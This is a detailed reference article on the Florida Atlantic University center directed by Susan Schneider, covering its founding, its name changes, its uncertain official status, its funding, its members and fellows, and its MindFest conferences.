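# The Center for the Future Mind at Florida Atlantic University: founding, structure and people

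## How the center was founded, what it set out to do, and how its name changed

The Center for the Future of AI, Mind and Society is a small interdisciplinary center at Florida Atlantic University (FAU), a public university in Boca Raton, Florida. Its members study what artificial intelligence (AI) and brain technology may mean for the human mind, and whether machines could have minds. The philosopher Susan Schneider has directed the center since 2020, when it started as the Center for the Future Mind. FAU opened in 1964 and has more than 30,000 students on six campuses, according to its own description in South Florida Hospital News. Almost everything on record about the center's founding comes from FAU's news pages, which exist partly to promote the university.

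Much of the center's work depends on the difference between consciousness and intelligence. In a *Q&A* with UConn Today (2020), Schneider defined consciousness as the felt quality of experience, what it is like from the inside to smell coffee or feel pain. Intelligence is the ability to do things such as solve problems or learn. A chess program can beat any human player although nobody has reason to think it feels anything, and a newborn can be in pain without being able to solve a puzzle. *Is AI Conscious?* (Schneider, Sahner, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025), a primer for policymakers and other non-philosophers, treats the two as separate concepts, as do the researchers quoted in the essay *The New AI Consciousness Paper*. Whether a sufficiently intelligent AI would also be conscious is an open question. Schneider told the Canadian broadcaster CBC in January 2022 that she was "pretty doubtful"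 that it must be, according to her entry in a directory of experts, ExpertFile's *Susan Schneider*. The answer matters morally because making a conscious household android clean without pay or consent could amount to slavery, an example of hers that the Library of Congress repeated in *25 for 25, "Artificial You"* (2025).

### Schneider before FAU

Schneider studied economics at Berkeley and turned to philosophy after studying in a communist country, according to *The Technological Future*, an early Florida Atlantic University article about the center. She wrote her doctorate at Rutgers University with Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind whom the article describes as an AI skeptic, and began working on AI and consciousness there. She then directed a research group at the University of Connecticut called AI, Mind and Society (AIMS).

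In 2019 she held two successive posts at the Library of Congress in Washington. She was first a Distinguished Visiting Scholar at its Kluge Center, and that autumn she took up the Baruch S. Blumberg NASA/Library of Congress Chair in Astrobiology, as the Library announced in *Kluge Center Welcomes Chairs and Distinguished Visiting Scholars* (2019). The chair is a senior position at the Kluge Center that dates from 2011 (NASA, 2019). FAU's biographies shorten the two posts to "Distinguished Scholar Chair" and "NASA chair", which makes them sound more permanent than they were. The first was a visit, and FAU itself gives the term of the second as 2019–2020. Sources also differ slightly on her rank at Connecticut. The Library of Congress in October 2019 and UConn Today in January 2020 both called her an associate professor, while FAU called her a professor in July 2020. She may have been promoted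 in between, or the wording may have been loose.

The book she finished at the Kluge Center, *Artificial You* (2019), matters more for the center than any of these titles. The first half covers whether sophisticated AI systems would be conscious and how anyone could tell. The second half is about the self and what happens to it when people put AI inside their heads. Schneider supports implants for patients with severe memory loss or paralysis, but she objects to widespread enhancement of healthy brains and to the hope, promoted by Elon Musk and others, of gradually "merging" with AI. She gave UConn Today the example of Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who uploads his memories to a ship's computer when he is about to be destroyed. She argues that Data does not survive this, because it is a conceptual mistake to think that a human or an android could move their thoughts into another format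 and still be the same individual.

### Three dates for one founding

On 31 October 2019, FAU advertised the job that brought Schneider to Florida. The PhilJobs notice, *Associate Professor*, offered the Dietrich Chair in Philosophy from August 2020. The chair is endowed, meaning that the returns on a gift fund it wholly or in part, and it came with a research budget, summer support and a light teaching load. The notice did not mention a center, but FAU expected the holder to build an externally funded research program with the College of Arts and Letters, which contains the philosophy department, and the Brain Institute, FAU's university-wide neuroscience institute.

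Burks (2020) announced the hire on 14 July 2020 in *FAU Hires Leading Philosopher and Futurist*, which does not mention a center either. It reports that the college, "in collaboration with FAU's Brain Institute", had hired Schneider to the Dietrich chair, and that she would bring her work on the ethics of AI and machine consciousness to FAU's research. The later article *The Technological Future* reverses the order by stating that FAU named Schneider to the chair "to lead the center". Perhaps FAU and Schneider had already discussed a center when she accepted, but on the published record it followed her appointment by a few months.

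Augliere, a university writer, dated the launch to November 2020 in *Exploring Mind in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the only source for the month. Her article is undated, but it uses the name Stiles-Nicholson Brain Institute, which the institute has had only since 2021, so she wrote it at least some weeks after the launch and possibly much later. Florida Atlantic University's *Center for the Future Mind Attracts Worldwide Attention* (2022) also dates the founding to 2020 but gives no month.

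In February 2023, FAU announced that a conference the following month "marks the grand opening" of the center (*FAU Center for the Future Mind Hosts Conference*, 2023). After the event, Burks (2023) repeated the phrase in *World Leaders in Artificial Intelligence Gather at FAU* and described the center's tasks in the future tense, although its work had begun well before. By April 2022, FAU was crediting the center with more than 40 members and with guest lecturers such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

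FAU never explained what was opening, but it was most likely the premises. Some of the conference sessions took place in the Gruber Sandbox, an AI laboratory in the campus library that Burks called "newly opened". The university reported in *Celebrating the Success of the Rubin and Cindy Gruber Sandbox* (2023) that it held a separate celebration for the laboratory on 23 March, a week after the conference began. The center was therefore founded in 2020, more than two years before its public ceremony in March 2023.

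### What the hosts wanted and what the center promised

The leaders of the two hosts gave different reasons for welcoming Schneider. Michael Horswell, dean of the College of Arts and Letters, told Burks that her research showed how vital philosophy is to scientific progress, and that the humanities "must be in dialogue with science and engineering". Randy Blakely, director of the Brain Institute, said Schneider would speed FAU's rise as a leading place for research and education on the mind's origins and future. Schneider said she wanted to connect AI, neuroscience, philosophy and psychology.

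Once the center existed, Blakely gave a more specific reason. He said in Augliere's *New Philosophical Center for the Future Mind Tackles Ethics of Advancing Neuroscience* that technology for monitoring and modifying the brain was advancing faster than anyone could deal with the ethical problems. The article opens with a case in which scientists edit the genes in a person's brain to prevent cognitive decline and permanently change the person's personality in the process. A neuroscience institute has an obvious use for a philosopher who can think about such cases. All of these remarks come from publicity for a new appointment, so they may not include everything the hosts had agreed on.

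The early articles are more useful where they describe the center's work as activities. Between them, Augliere's article on the launch and the university's article of April 2022 list four:

- bringing neuroscientists, psychologists, computer scientists, philosophers and others together around common goals;
- supporting research where AI and brain science meet;
- informing the public, through presentations, television appearances, interviews and opinion articles;
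- advising Congress on AI policy and ethics.

FAU attached no numbers or deadlines to these goals, so a reader can only roughly check them against what the center later did. "Supporting research" is especially vague, since it could mean funding a project, housing it, or simply listing it. Augliere did name some early projects, on brain enhancement, healthy aging, building a "virtual brain", and surveillance by AI systems such as Siri and Alexa.

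Schneider was already advising Congress before she came to Florida, but FAU has described this work in two ways. In July 2020, Burks wrote that her work had taken her to Washington "to testify before Congress". *The Technological Future* says she "meets with members of Congress and gives presentations". Testifying normally means giving formal evidence to a committee, which leaves a public record. The second description is safer to rely on because it claims less.

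### From brain chips to chatbots

In its first years the center presented itself largely through the second half of Schneider's book, *Artificial You*. The book begins in 2045 in an imaginary shop, the Center for Mind Design, that sells brain enhancements. In the extract Schneider published in *Science Focus*, "Human Calculator" gives buyers savant-level mathematical ability and "Zen Garden" gives them the meditative states of a Zen master. *The Technological Future* opens with the questions of whether readers would accept a microchip for savant-level mathematics, and at what point further enhancement would mean they no longer existed. In April 2022 Florida Atlantic University was still introducing the center with the Zen master chip and Musk's implant company, Neuralink.

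An older version of the home page of the Center for the Future Mind, from 2023 or later, has the same concerns. Its questions included whether there should be an upper limit on technologies that extend lives or redesign minds, and whether people should, or even could, merge with AI. Whether AI could surpass human intelligence was only one of several questions. By November 2026 the questions on the home page were about how machine intelligence compares with human intelligence, what language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can and cannot know, and what being human will mean. The conference page for the Center for the Future of AI, Mind & Society's *MindFest 2027* describes the center still more broadly, as "dedicated to navigating the future of artificial intelligence", an issue with cultural, intellectual and economic implications. That description does not mention brain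 implants or neuroscience.

The likely cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, two years after the center's launch. FAU has not said so, but the timing fits, and speakers at the March 2023 conference were already discussing whether chatbots could be sentient. Machine consciousness was not a new subject for the center, since it fills the first half of Schneider's book and was in the announcement of her hire. But the emphasis shifted from AI inside human heads to AI as a separate kind of mind and a force in society. That moved the center's public description some way from the problem Blakely had wanted help with, the ethics of altering brains.

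### The names

The oldest name for the center may be "FAU Initiative on the Future of the Mind". According to one version of her Florida Atlantic University profile, *Dr. Susan Schneider*, Schneider was leading the initiative "in collaboration with Brain Institute". The broadcaster Closer To Truth has the same text on its page *Susan Schneider*. Neither copy is dated. The name would fit the months between Schneider's hiring and the launch, when FAU had a director but no center, but it could also be a loose description from later on.

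The center was called the "Center for the Future Mind" from its launch until 2025. PhilEvents' listing *MindFest 2025* used that name for the March 2025 conference, as did the center's *Newsletter* afterwards. On 15 May 2025, the university's article *FAU's Mindfest 2025 Gathered Experts to Explore the Future of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) called the host the "Center for the Future Mind: Shaping the Future of AI, Mind and Society", then used the short old name further down the page. Another FAU article from 2025, *MindFest 2025*, uses the present name throughout. Outside FAU, the wording remained inconsistent for longer. Nautilus's author note *Susan Schneider*, beside an article of 26 June 2025, has the words in a different order, "Center for the Future of Mind, AI, and Society". PRISM, an organization that Schneider advises, still uses the old name on its page *Susan Schneider*.

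No dated announcement of the name change has been found, and neither of the two FAU articles from 2025 mentions it. The words "AI, Mind and Society" in the current name were also the name of the group that Schneider directed in Connecticut, and the center now uses that group's initials, AIMS. The new name also suits the center's broader mission better than the old one did. Either consideration could have prompted the change, but FAU has not said that either did. The center's e-mail address still begins with "futuremind".

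Old headlines on FAU's website are an unreliable guide to when the name changed, because some were later edited to use the new name. The older home page listed a news item as "Florida Atlantic Mindfest 2023 Marks Grand Opening of Center for the Future Mind". In the *News Archive* of the Center for the Future of AI, Mind & Society, the same headline ends with the new name, although the item is two years older than the earliest dated use of that name. The headline of an item about the arrival of two postdoctoral researchers was changed in the same way. The university's press release of February 2023 kept its original wording, so the press releases are better evidence of what the center was called at the time.

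## The center's standing in the university, its premises and its money

At Florida's public universities, "center" is an official category as well as a name. The Florida Board of Governors oversees these universities, and its *10.015 Institutes and Centers* (2025) lists three classes of center. State of Florida centers have a statewide mission and need the Board's approval. The legislature creates a second class by law and usually funds those centers directly. The third class is university centers, which a university can set up by itself and whose budgets it controls. If Schneider's center has official status, it is almost certainly a university center.

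### How FAU creates a center

Florida Atlantic University's *Regulation 2.006 Institutes and Centers*, last amended on 8 April 2025, contains the rules for university centers. A center's founders first take their plan to the head of the unit that will host it, such as a dean or department chair. They then need approval from the provost, the university's chief academic officer, or from the vice president in charge of the host unit. The vice president for research makes the final decision.

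After that, FAU must review the center at least every seven years. The reviewers must judge how far the center has met its goals and whether the university still needs it, and the vice president for research can suspend or disband it based on the review. A name change goes through the same offices, and the host must justify it. State rules also give the university 30 days to notify the Board of a new or renamed center. For a new center, the notice must include the amount and sources of its funding.

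When the center launched in November 2020, the June 2019 version of Florida Atlantic University's *Regulation 2.006 Institutes and Centers* was still in force. Under that version, the provost made the final decision and FAU reviewed every center annually. A center needed at least two members, including a professor or other faculty member whom FAU had formally assigned to it and paid for the work. A unit without approval was not supposed to call itself a center. The 2023 version kept that sentence but replaced the annual reviews with the seven-year rule, and the 2025 version dropped the sentence. If the center has been official since its launch, its first seven-year review is due by November 2027.

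### Missing from the lists

Florida Atlantic University's public list, *Centers*, had 31 entries in October 2026, from a center for marine materials to an institute that teaches English. Schneider's center was not listed under either of its names.

Two older state inventories omit it as well. The Florida Board of Governors (2021) counted 34 active centers at FAU on 12 July 2021, eight months after the launch. The Florida Board of Governors (2023) counted 29 on 3 March 2023, two weeks before the "grand opening". The 2021 inventory, which gives founding years, lists no FAU center founded after 2013. It does list centers that other Florida universities founded in 2020 and 2021, so the state was adding new ones at the time. No later edition was found, and FAU may have registered the center since.

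The center may be official and the lists incomplete. FAU's own list is weaker evidence than it once was, because by October 2026 state rules no longer required FAU to keep it complete. In October 2024 the Florida Board of Governors' *10.015 Institutes and Centers* (2024) required every university to publish a full list of its centers and keep it current. The Board dropped that requirement in December 2025 and took back the official inventory, according to its *Public Notice of Approval of Amendment to Board of Governors Regulation 10.015* (2025).

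Alternatively, the two hosts may run the center as a joint project without a separate charter. An older home page of the Center for the Future Mind describes it as an "initiative" sponsored by the college and the Brain Institute. The philosopher Richard Shusterman's Center for Body, Mind and Culture is also missing from the official lists, though it appears on a college page, *Endowed Chairs*. FAU may let professors use the word "center" loosely, or the lists may be incomplete.

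FAU let its autism center operate for years before completing the center's paperwork. The vice president for research told the trustees in Florida Atlantic University's *Center for Autism and Related Disabilities (CARD) Application for State Recognition* (2025) that the center had received state money every year since fiscal year 2011 without going through the official process or getting a state ID number. The case is only a loose parallel to the Center for the Future Mind because the autism center exists under a state law.

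An approval from 2020, a state ID number or a request to change the name would settle the matter, but none has turned up. The request would be an especially good test because, according to a summary for the trustees, FAU added its procedure for name changes in the amendments of April 2025, about five weeks before the words "AI, Mind and Society" appeared beside the old name in a dated FAU article.

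For an outsider, the main practical difference is that official status produces records. The trustees' papers on the autism center also contain reviews of two other centers. One of them, a marine biotechnology center that the legislature established, had published 16 papers and raised $4.8 million from outside sponsors in five years. Nobody appears to have published a comparable review of Schneider's center.

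### What the two hosts supply

The College of Arts and Letters appears to supply more of the center's staff. It employs Schneider, and Florida Atlantic University's *Core Team* page also lists the assistant director and a philosophy professor as members of the college. The fourth core team member belongs to the College of Science, which FAU does not call a host. The College of Science also runs the MPCR Lab, a machine perception and robotics research group that shares people and space with the center. In practice, the center therefore depends on at least three parts of the university.

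The Brain Institute's contribution is less clear. Burks reported that the institute helped recruit Schneider. Its director, Randy Blakely, is a member of the center, and two of the doctoral students on the members page hold Brain Institute fellowships. The institute also publicized the center by running Augliere's early articles in its magazine. Florida Atlantic University presents the center alongside the Brain Institute and the university's oceanographic institute on a page about giving. Neither host has published how much money or staff time it contributes, so "sponsor" could mean anything from a regular budget to the use of a room and a website.

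### Three addresses

FAU's pages connect the center with three places. The older home page placed it in the Gruber Sandbox, and in November 2026 the members page still listed Schneider there. By then, the *Contact Us* page of the Center for the Future of AI, Mind & Society gave a different address on the Boca Raton campus, office SO 278. That page's section on the Brain Institute gives the institute's address in Jupiter.

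These pages probably contradict each other less than they seem to. The Jupiter address belongs to the host, and nothing on the page suggests that the center has rooms there. SO is the code for the building where the college's philosophers have their offices, and the center's telephone number is the one the college lists for Schneider. SO 278 is therefore probably the administrative office, while members work with the lab and hold some events in the Sandbox, which the center shares with others and does not own.

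### Money for the center itself

Apart from the hosts' unspecified support, the only outside research money for the center that FAU's pages report came from Cisco Systems, the networking equipment maker. Schneider's undated note, *The Center Receives Research Gift from Cisco Systems*, credited the gift entirely to the ideas of Rachel St. Clair, then a postdoctoral researcher at the center. FAU's *Postdoc Spotlight*, published on 28 March 2023, reported that St. Clair had "recently" won the money, so it probably arrived in late 2022 or early 2023. Neither page gives the amount.

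The two accounts also differ on what the money was and who received it. Schneider called it a gift to the center and named herself as a principal investigator, one of the researchers in charge. The later article calls it a grant to St. Clair. The difference matters for a budget because a grant normally pays for a defined project, while a gift may leave the recipient more freedom. Whichever this was, there was a defined project, titled "Using High-Dimensional Computing for Knowledge Graphs Towards Efficient General Intelligence".

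A knowledge graph stores information as a network of points and connecting lines. As a program that uses one keeps learning, the network grows very quickly, which slows the program down and uses up memory. St. Clair proposed to make the graphs more efficient with hyperdimensional computing, which represents each item as a very long list of numbers. She expected this to help programs learn new things without forgetting old ones. The project is technical AI research and not closely related to the ethics of brain implants, but Schneider also found it philosophically interesting because it combined symbols with deep learning. Jerry Fodor, Schneider's doctoral supervisor, had defended symbols against early advocates of deep learning.

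The center had a second postdoctoral researcher at the time, the philosopher Steven Gubka, whose post it shared with the philosophy department. FAU has not said who paid either salary.

### Money for the hosts and their facilities

Much larger gifts have gone to the center's surroundings. Rubin and Cindy Gruber, a couple who had worked in telecommunications and marketing, gave FAU $1 million for the Sandbox and for student scholarships, according to the Boca Raton Tribune's *FAU Receives $1 Million from Rubin and Cindy Gruber*. The article does not break down the sum. The money was to help renovate 3,400 square feet of the library as a home for the MPCR Lab and a place for students from across the university to work with AI. The laboratory's page, Florida Atlantic University's *People*, dates the gift to 2019. That was before the center existed and before Schneider came to FAU, so the Grubers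 cannot have given the money for her center. The center benefited later by moving into the room.

David Nicholson's $10 million gift for the Brain Institute came in June 2021, seven months after the center's launch. Perry (2021), in *$10 Million Gift to Name the Stiles-Nicholson Brain Institute*, broke it down into $9.22 million for the institute and $780,000 for a community science education program. The $9.22 million added to $35 million that the legislature had already put into a new neuroscience building. It was also meant to pay for a professorship for Blakely, an academy for science teachers and a center for research on diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's. Perry did not mention Schneider's center. The institute is one of the center's hosts, but there is no evidence that any of the gift reached the center.

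The Dietrich endowment is more closely tied to the center because it supports the director's chair, but it is older than the center. In October 2018 the philosophy department originally wanted a specialist in bioethics, medical ethics or environmental ethics for the chair (Florida Atlantic University's *Associate Professor or Professor*). Three months later it widened the search to include the philosophy of technology and of mind (Florida Atlantic University's *William F. Dietrich Professor of Philosophy*). Presumably neither search filled the post, since FAU advertised it again in October 2019 and then hired Schneider.

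In July 2019 the college also used the endowment to offer a one-semester visiting post in fields such as ethics and the philosophy of race, with a $40,000 salary and $5,000 for events (Florida Atlantic University's *Dietrich Visiting Scholar of Philosophy*). The money therefore belongs to philosophy at FAU and would presumably stay there if Schneider left. She may spend some of her research budget on the center, but FAU has not published the size of that budget or what she uses it for.

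On its pages about the chair, FAU does not explain who William F. Dietrich was or when the endowment began. Nothing connects the chair with William S. Dietrich II, a Pittsburgh donor with a similar name.

An award can also appear on the center's website without being its income. In November 2026 the home page linked to news of a $26 million engineering research center for streetscapes, funded by the National Science Foundation. The website has long mixed the center's own news with that of its members and the wider university, and the members include the head of FAU's institute for smarter cities. A research grant pays for the project and the investigators it names. The university keeps part of the overhead, the share of a grant that covers general costs such as buildings and administration. According to the trustees' papers on the autism center, FAU's research division passes up to 15 percent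 of the overhead back to the college associated with the award. A center with no part in the project would receive nothing from the grant or its overhead.

### Money the center is asking for

The Center for the Future of AI, Mind & Society is also looking for sponsors for its next conference, MindFest 2027. For $1,000, it offers recognition in the main conference materials. For $5,000 to $10,000, a sponsor can support one part of the program, such as a reception, workshop or keynote session. Sponsoring the conference dinner costs $15,000 to $20,000, and $30,000 buys the most publicity, as a leading supporter of the whole event. These are asking prices, and the page does not name anyone who has paid them. They still give some idea of the center's scale, since it treats $30,000 as a major contribution.

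The center's contact page has a donation link and names Esther Swann as the person donors can write to. These donations probably go through the Florida Atlantic University Foundation, a separate nonprofit that holds and distributes gifts to the university.

No budget for the center is public, and neither is a total for its grants and donations. Grant databases may contain awards to Schneider that FAU's news pages do not mention. FAU describes its university centers as "self-supporting". If the center is officially one of them, it would need outside money, and the state should have figures on its funding, because universities must report the amount and sources of every active center's funding to the Board each year.

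## Who runs the center and who belongs to it

Schneider still directs the center, but the posts below hers have changed, and FAU's pages from 2026 list different people in them. Augliere reported that she initially appointed Elan Barenholtz associate director. Barenholtz is an associate professor of psychology who, like Schneider, earned his doctorate at Rutgers. He began by running experiments on human perception and later co-founded the MPCR Lab and the Gruber Sandbox, so the center was linked to both laboratories from the start.

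By July 2026 the home page of the Center for the Future of AI, Mind & Society listed Mark Bailey as associate director and Barenholtz as assistant director. This comes from a copy on Florida Atlantic University's development site, but the live home page listed the same titles on 17 November. Three days later, the university's members page listed Vito Borio as assistant director and Barenholtz only as an associate professor in the core team. It did not mention Bailey.

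| Page | Date published or saved | Associate director | Assistant director |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 5 April 2022 | Barenholtz | Not given |
| Home page, development copy | July 2026 | Bailey | Barenholtz |
| Gruber Sandbox staff page | August 2026 | Barenholtz | Not given |
| Home page | 17 November 2026 | Bailey | Barenholtz |
| Members page | 20 November 2026 | Not given | Borio |

The Sandbox page is the easiest to discount because its text is years old. Florida Atlantic University still describes Rachel St. Clair there as a doctoral candidate, although she finished her doctorate in 2022.

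The center may have two assistant directors, in which case the home page and the members page are both right. Borio's entry lists no department or academic rank, and he wrote the university's article on the 2025 conference (Borio (2025)). Both facts would fit an administrative job alongside Barenholtz's academic one. Bailey's absence looks more like an oversight. He was a fellow before he became associate director, and someone may have taken him off the list of fellows without adding him to the core team.

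### Mark Bailey's move

Before joining the center, Bailey worked as a data scientist on AI programs for the US Department of Defense and then chaired the department of cyber intelligence and data science at the National Intelligence University, according to Closer To Truth's *Mark Bailey*. The university, in Bethesda, Maryland, trained mid-career intelligence professionals. Bailey writes about AI in national security. In his 2025 book on autonomous weapons, he argues that humans may never fully understand how AI makes decisions, because AI and humans solve the same problems differently, according to Air University Press' review *Unknowable Minds*.

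An older home page of the Center for the Future Mind listed him as a Distinguished Senior Fellow on Artificial Intelligence, Complexity and Risk. He worked elsewhere at the time, and the captions in Borio's article still gave his affiliation as the National Intelligence University as of the March 2025 conference.

Five months later, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that it would transfer the university's intelligence programs to the National Defense University. It considered the programs too narrow to need their own university. The National Intelligence University was to close by 1 June 2026, according to a memo that Barnes described for the New York Times News Service. The transfer seems to have gone ahead, since the National Defense University now has a page for a *National Intelligence College*.

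By July 2026 Bailey was a research affiliate professor in FAU's College of Engineering and Computer Science. An affiliate title often means a looser tie to a university than an ordinary professorship, and FAU has not said whether it pays him. The closure of his old university probably explains the move, but no source gives his reason or the date he left. The development copy of the home page also listed him as co-founder of DataField Intelligence, but the live page does not.

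### Sixty-one names

Florida Atlantic University wrote in April 2022 that the center's more than 40 members came "from across the University", but Augliere included outside fellows in that figure, so not all of them worked or studied at FAU. The members page of 20 November 2026 listed 61 people: a core team of four, 20 other faculty, 21 fellows and 16 students. By these counts, membership had grown by up to half in four and a half years.

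The 20 faculty come from seven colleges. The College of Science has eight and the College of Arts and Letters has five. Three are in engineering and computer science, and medicine, nursing, social work and the honors college have one each. Four of the 20 are psychologists and only two are philosophers. The others include an astrophysicist, a nursing scholar and an architect who directs a laboratory for creative AI.

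All 20 hold posts elsewhere at FAU, and their entries list those posts rather than their roles at the center. The same is true of three members of the core team. Of the 24 people, only Borio has a job title that refers to the center. The page does not give anyone's joining date or time commitment, so a professor listed there may be running a project or may only have agreed to be listed.

Garrett Mindt, the core team's other philosopher, is an assistant professor who has spoken publicly on machine intelligence and the future of knowledge. Among the other faculty, William Hahn probably has the closest ties to the center. He has a background in mathematics and physics, and works on neural networks and medical imaging. He helped create Astro, FAU's robot dog, and supervised St. Clair's dissertation. He runs the MPCR Lab with Barenholtz and Schneider, according to the lab's *Lab Members*. The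 lab lists him as an associate professor but the center lists him as an assistant professor, so one of the lists is probably out of date.

Of the center's 16 students, four were current members of the MPCR Lab in September 2026 and four were alumni of it. The center's list may still be current, because someone can leave a lab and remain a student. Nine of the 16 are doctoral students, one is another graduate student and five are undergraduates. The last, Matt Trask, is an "affiliate researcher" whom the lab describes as a community member, so he may not be a student.

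### The fellows

The center's best-known members are among its 21 fellows, 12 of whom have some version of the title "Distinguished Senior Fellow". Stephen Wolfram founded the software company Wolfram Research and created the mathematics program Mathematica. Lenore and Manuel Blum are computer scientists whom an April 2022 FAU article linked to Carnegie Mellon University. Edwin Turner is an astrophysicist, and David Sahner is a physician who wrote the primer *Is AI Conscious?* with Schneider, Bailey and two others. Stuart Hameroff, the fellow in "Quantum Consciousness", is an anesthesiologist known for the theory that consciousness depends on quantum processes inside brain cells. Most researchers in the field do not accept this theory.

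Several of the others work on law, government and security. Jerry McNerney is a former Democratic congressman from California with a doctorate in mathematics. Kevin Frazier, the Law and Society Fellow, was also a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law when he spoke at the center's 2025 conference. Kyle Kilian's title covers AI and global catastrophic risk, meaning disasters that could kill or harm people worldwide. In March 2023 he was an intelligence officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, where he led a team that was bringing AI into the agency's methods, according to Homeland Security Today's *Dr. Mark Bailey and Kyle Kilian*. He had recently graduated from the university where Bailey taught. It is unclear whether he still works at the agency.

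The members page lists each fellow's title and name but no employer. Cody Turner, the Future of Consciousness Fellow, is an assistant professor at Bentley University. He writes in his PhilPeople profile, *Cody Turner*, that he previously held research posts at the University of Massachusetts Boston and Notre Dame. Closer To Truth's *Julia Mossbridge* lists Mossbridge's position as the center's "Human Potential" fellow among several current affiliations. The others include a nonprofit she co-founded, a consulting role and an institute that bears her name.

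For most of these people, the fellowship is probably honorary. The title shows that the center wanted to be associated with someone, and presumably that the person agreed, but not that they have a salary or an office at FAU or have done any work for the center. Even the more modest title of Research Fellow, which the AI researcher Cameron Berg and one other person hold, comes with no description of duties.

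Joint work is better evidence of an active connection. Sahner worked on the primer, and Kilian wrote a *Wall Street Journal* article with Schneider that is in the news archive of the Center for the Future of AI, Mind & Society. By this measure, some lesser-known fellows are more clearly involved than some famous ones.

### Where the postdoctoral researchers went

The center's postdoctoral researchers are the clearest sign that it has had its own research staff, because a postdoctoral post is normally a paid, full-time research job for someone who has recently finished a doctorate. Schneider welcomed two of them, Steven Gubka and Rachel St. Clair, at the same time.

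Gubka, who has a doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin, was the fellow for "Neuroethics, Intelligence, and Society". He studied the ethics of what people do in virtual worlds, the value of virtual friendships, and how software that reads emotions from faces might affect the way people manage their feelings. The university's postdoctoral office named Schneider as his mentor and placed him in the College of Arts and Letters (Florida Atlantic University's *Steven Gubka*), so he held an actual post at FAU.

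He no longer appears on the members page, but he has continued to work on the same subjects. His publications on PhilPeople, a website where philosophers post their work, include a paper on emotion recognition by AI and a 2025 reply to Schneider on chatbots and knowledge. The sources found do not list his current job.

St. Clair co-founded Simuli, which designs computer hardware for AI, with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in August 2021 and is now its chief executive. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Rachel Aileen StClair* lists her as a postdoctoral researcher and fellow at the center from 2021 to 2023. It also dates her doctorate to 2022, so she cannot have been a postdoctoral researcher in the usual sense for all of that time.

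In November 2026 the center still listed her as its Machine Intelligence Fellow, although she now headed an outside company. She had used that title as a student in the MPCR Lab and then, with "Postdoctoral" added, as a researcher employed at the center.

The members page lists one postdoctoral fellow, Sarah Malanowski. Her FAU page, saved on 2 December 2026, lists her as an instructor in philosophy and does not mention a postdoctoral post (Florida Atlantic University's *Sarah Malanowski*). She works on biomedical ethics, the philosophy of cognitive science and the philosophy of games, and wrote a book about gaming with Nicholas Baima, who chairs FAU's philosophy department and is also a member of the center. She may hold both posts, but her title on the center's page is more likely out of date, in which case the center had no postdoctoral researcher at the end of 2026.

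### Visitors and former members

Some of the best-known people named on the center's website have never been on its list of members. The older home page linked to a talk at the center by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and to a discussion in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, explained why he wanted to stop the development of systems beyond GPT-4. The philosopher David Chalmers spoke at the 2024 conference. None of the three was on the members page in November 2026.

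The center's guest lecturers are easy to confuse with its fellows. The April 2022 article lists the cognitive scientist Bernard Baars, Lenore and Manuel Blum, Stephen Wolfram and Stuart Russell as guest lecturers. Baars, the Blums and Wolfram were fellows by November 2026, but Russell was not. Lecturing at the center may lead to a fellowship, or the center may invite existing fellows to lecture. The article does not identify which of the five had a title at the time.

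The center's video page, Florida Atlantic University's *Videos*, mixes the groups even more. It has recordings of members such as Barenholtz and Hahn next to ones of Chalmers, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the economist Robin Hanson. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the physicist Max Tegmark are also on the page because they were on a panel with Schneider at the World Science Festival, an event run by another organization.

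The center's membership has also changed, with no announcement of who left. In a 2025 newsletter, the center welcomed four new members: Mossbridge; Jonathan Iwry, who works on technology law and policy; Alan Kunz-Lomelin, an assistant professor of social work at FAU; and Zoltan Istvan, founder of the Transhumanist Party. The first three were on the page in November 2026, but Istvan was not. Andrea Miller, the communication scholar who led the center's early project on AI surveillance, was also missing, as was Stephen Hoover, a doctoral student still listed on the video page as an "AI Safety Pre-doctoral Fellow".

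Bailey was missing from the members page in the same week that the home page named him associate director, so the other absences may not mean that those people have left. Istvan, Miller and Hoover probably have, but nothing on FAU's pages confirms it.

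## What the center has done: conferences, research and advice to policymakers

The center began with guest lectures and the four research projects that Augliere named. Only Andrea Miller's project, on AI surveillance, was described in much detail. Florida Atlantic University reported in an April 2022 article that it covered military systems, weapons, social media platforms and personal assistants. The article did not mention the other three projects. No paper or final report from any of the four has been found. The projects may have ended early, or members may have continued them as their own research.

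The same article said the members worked closely with Scripps Research and the Max Planck Florida Institute for Neuroscience, but named no joint project. The lectures are easier to confirm because the center kept recordings. Yoshua Bengio spoke about neural networks for conscious processing and causal reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky spoke about GPT-4, probably in 2023 or later, since OpenAI released the model in March 2023. The center therefore seems to have kept inviting speakers after its conferences began.

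### MindFest

The center has held its public conference, MindFest, three times. The first was on 16 and 17 March 2023. Anand Vaidya, a philosopher at San Jose State University, opened it with ideas about consciousness from two schools of Indian philosophy, Vedānta and Sāṃkhya. A panel then discussed beings that cannot describe their experiences. Claudia Passos-Ferreira spoke about infants, and Carlos Montemayor discussed the different ways people approach consciousness in animals and in AI. FAU's Garrett Mindt asked whether cerebral organoids, small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue, could be conscious.

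Most of the rest was about AI. Ben Goertzel argued that the neural networks then getting most of the attention were fundamentally unsuited to reaching human-level intelligence. On the second day, speakers discussed whether the internet's chatbots, search engines and other services might together form an intelligence, and whether ChatGPT or Google's LaMDA might be sentient. David Chalmers argued in a public lecture that people can live meaningful lives in virtual reality. In *World Leaders Converge at Florida Atlantic’s Inaugural Mindfest* (March 2023), Burks put attendance at more than 100 "leaders" in AI, philosophy and neuroscience. She named seven speakers, so the larger figure probably includes the audience.

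Florida Atlantic University scheduled the second conference for 1 and 2 February 2024, with the theme "Digital Physics, Chatbot Epistemology, and the Future of AGI". Digital physics is the idea that the universe is fundamentally a kind of computation. Chatbot epistemology is about what chatbots know and what people can learn from them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's.

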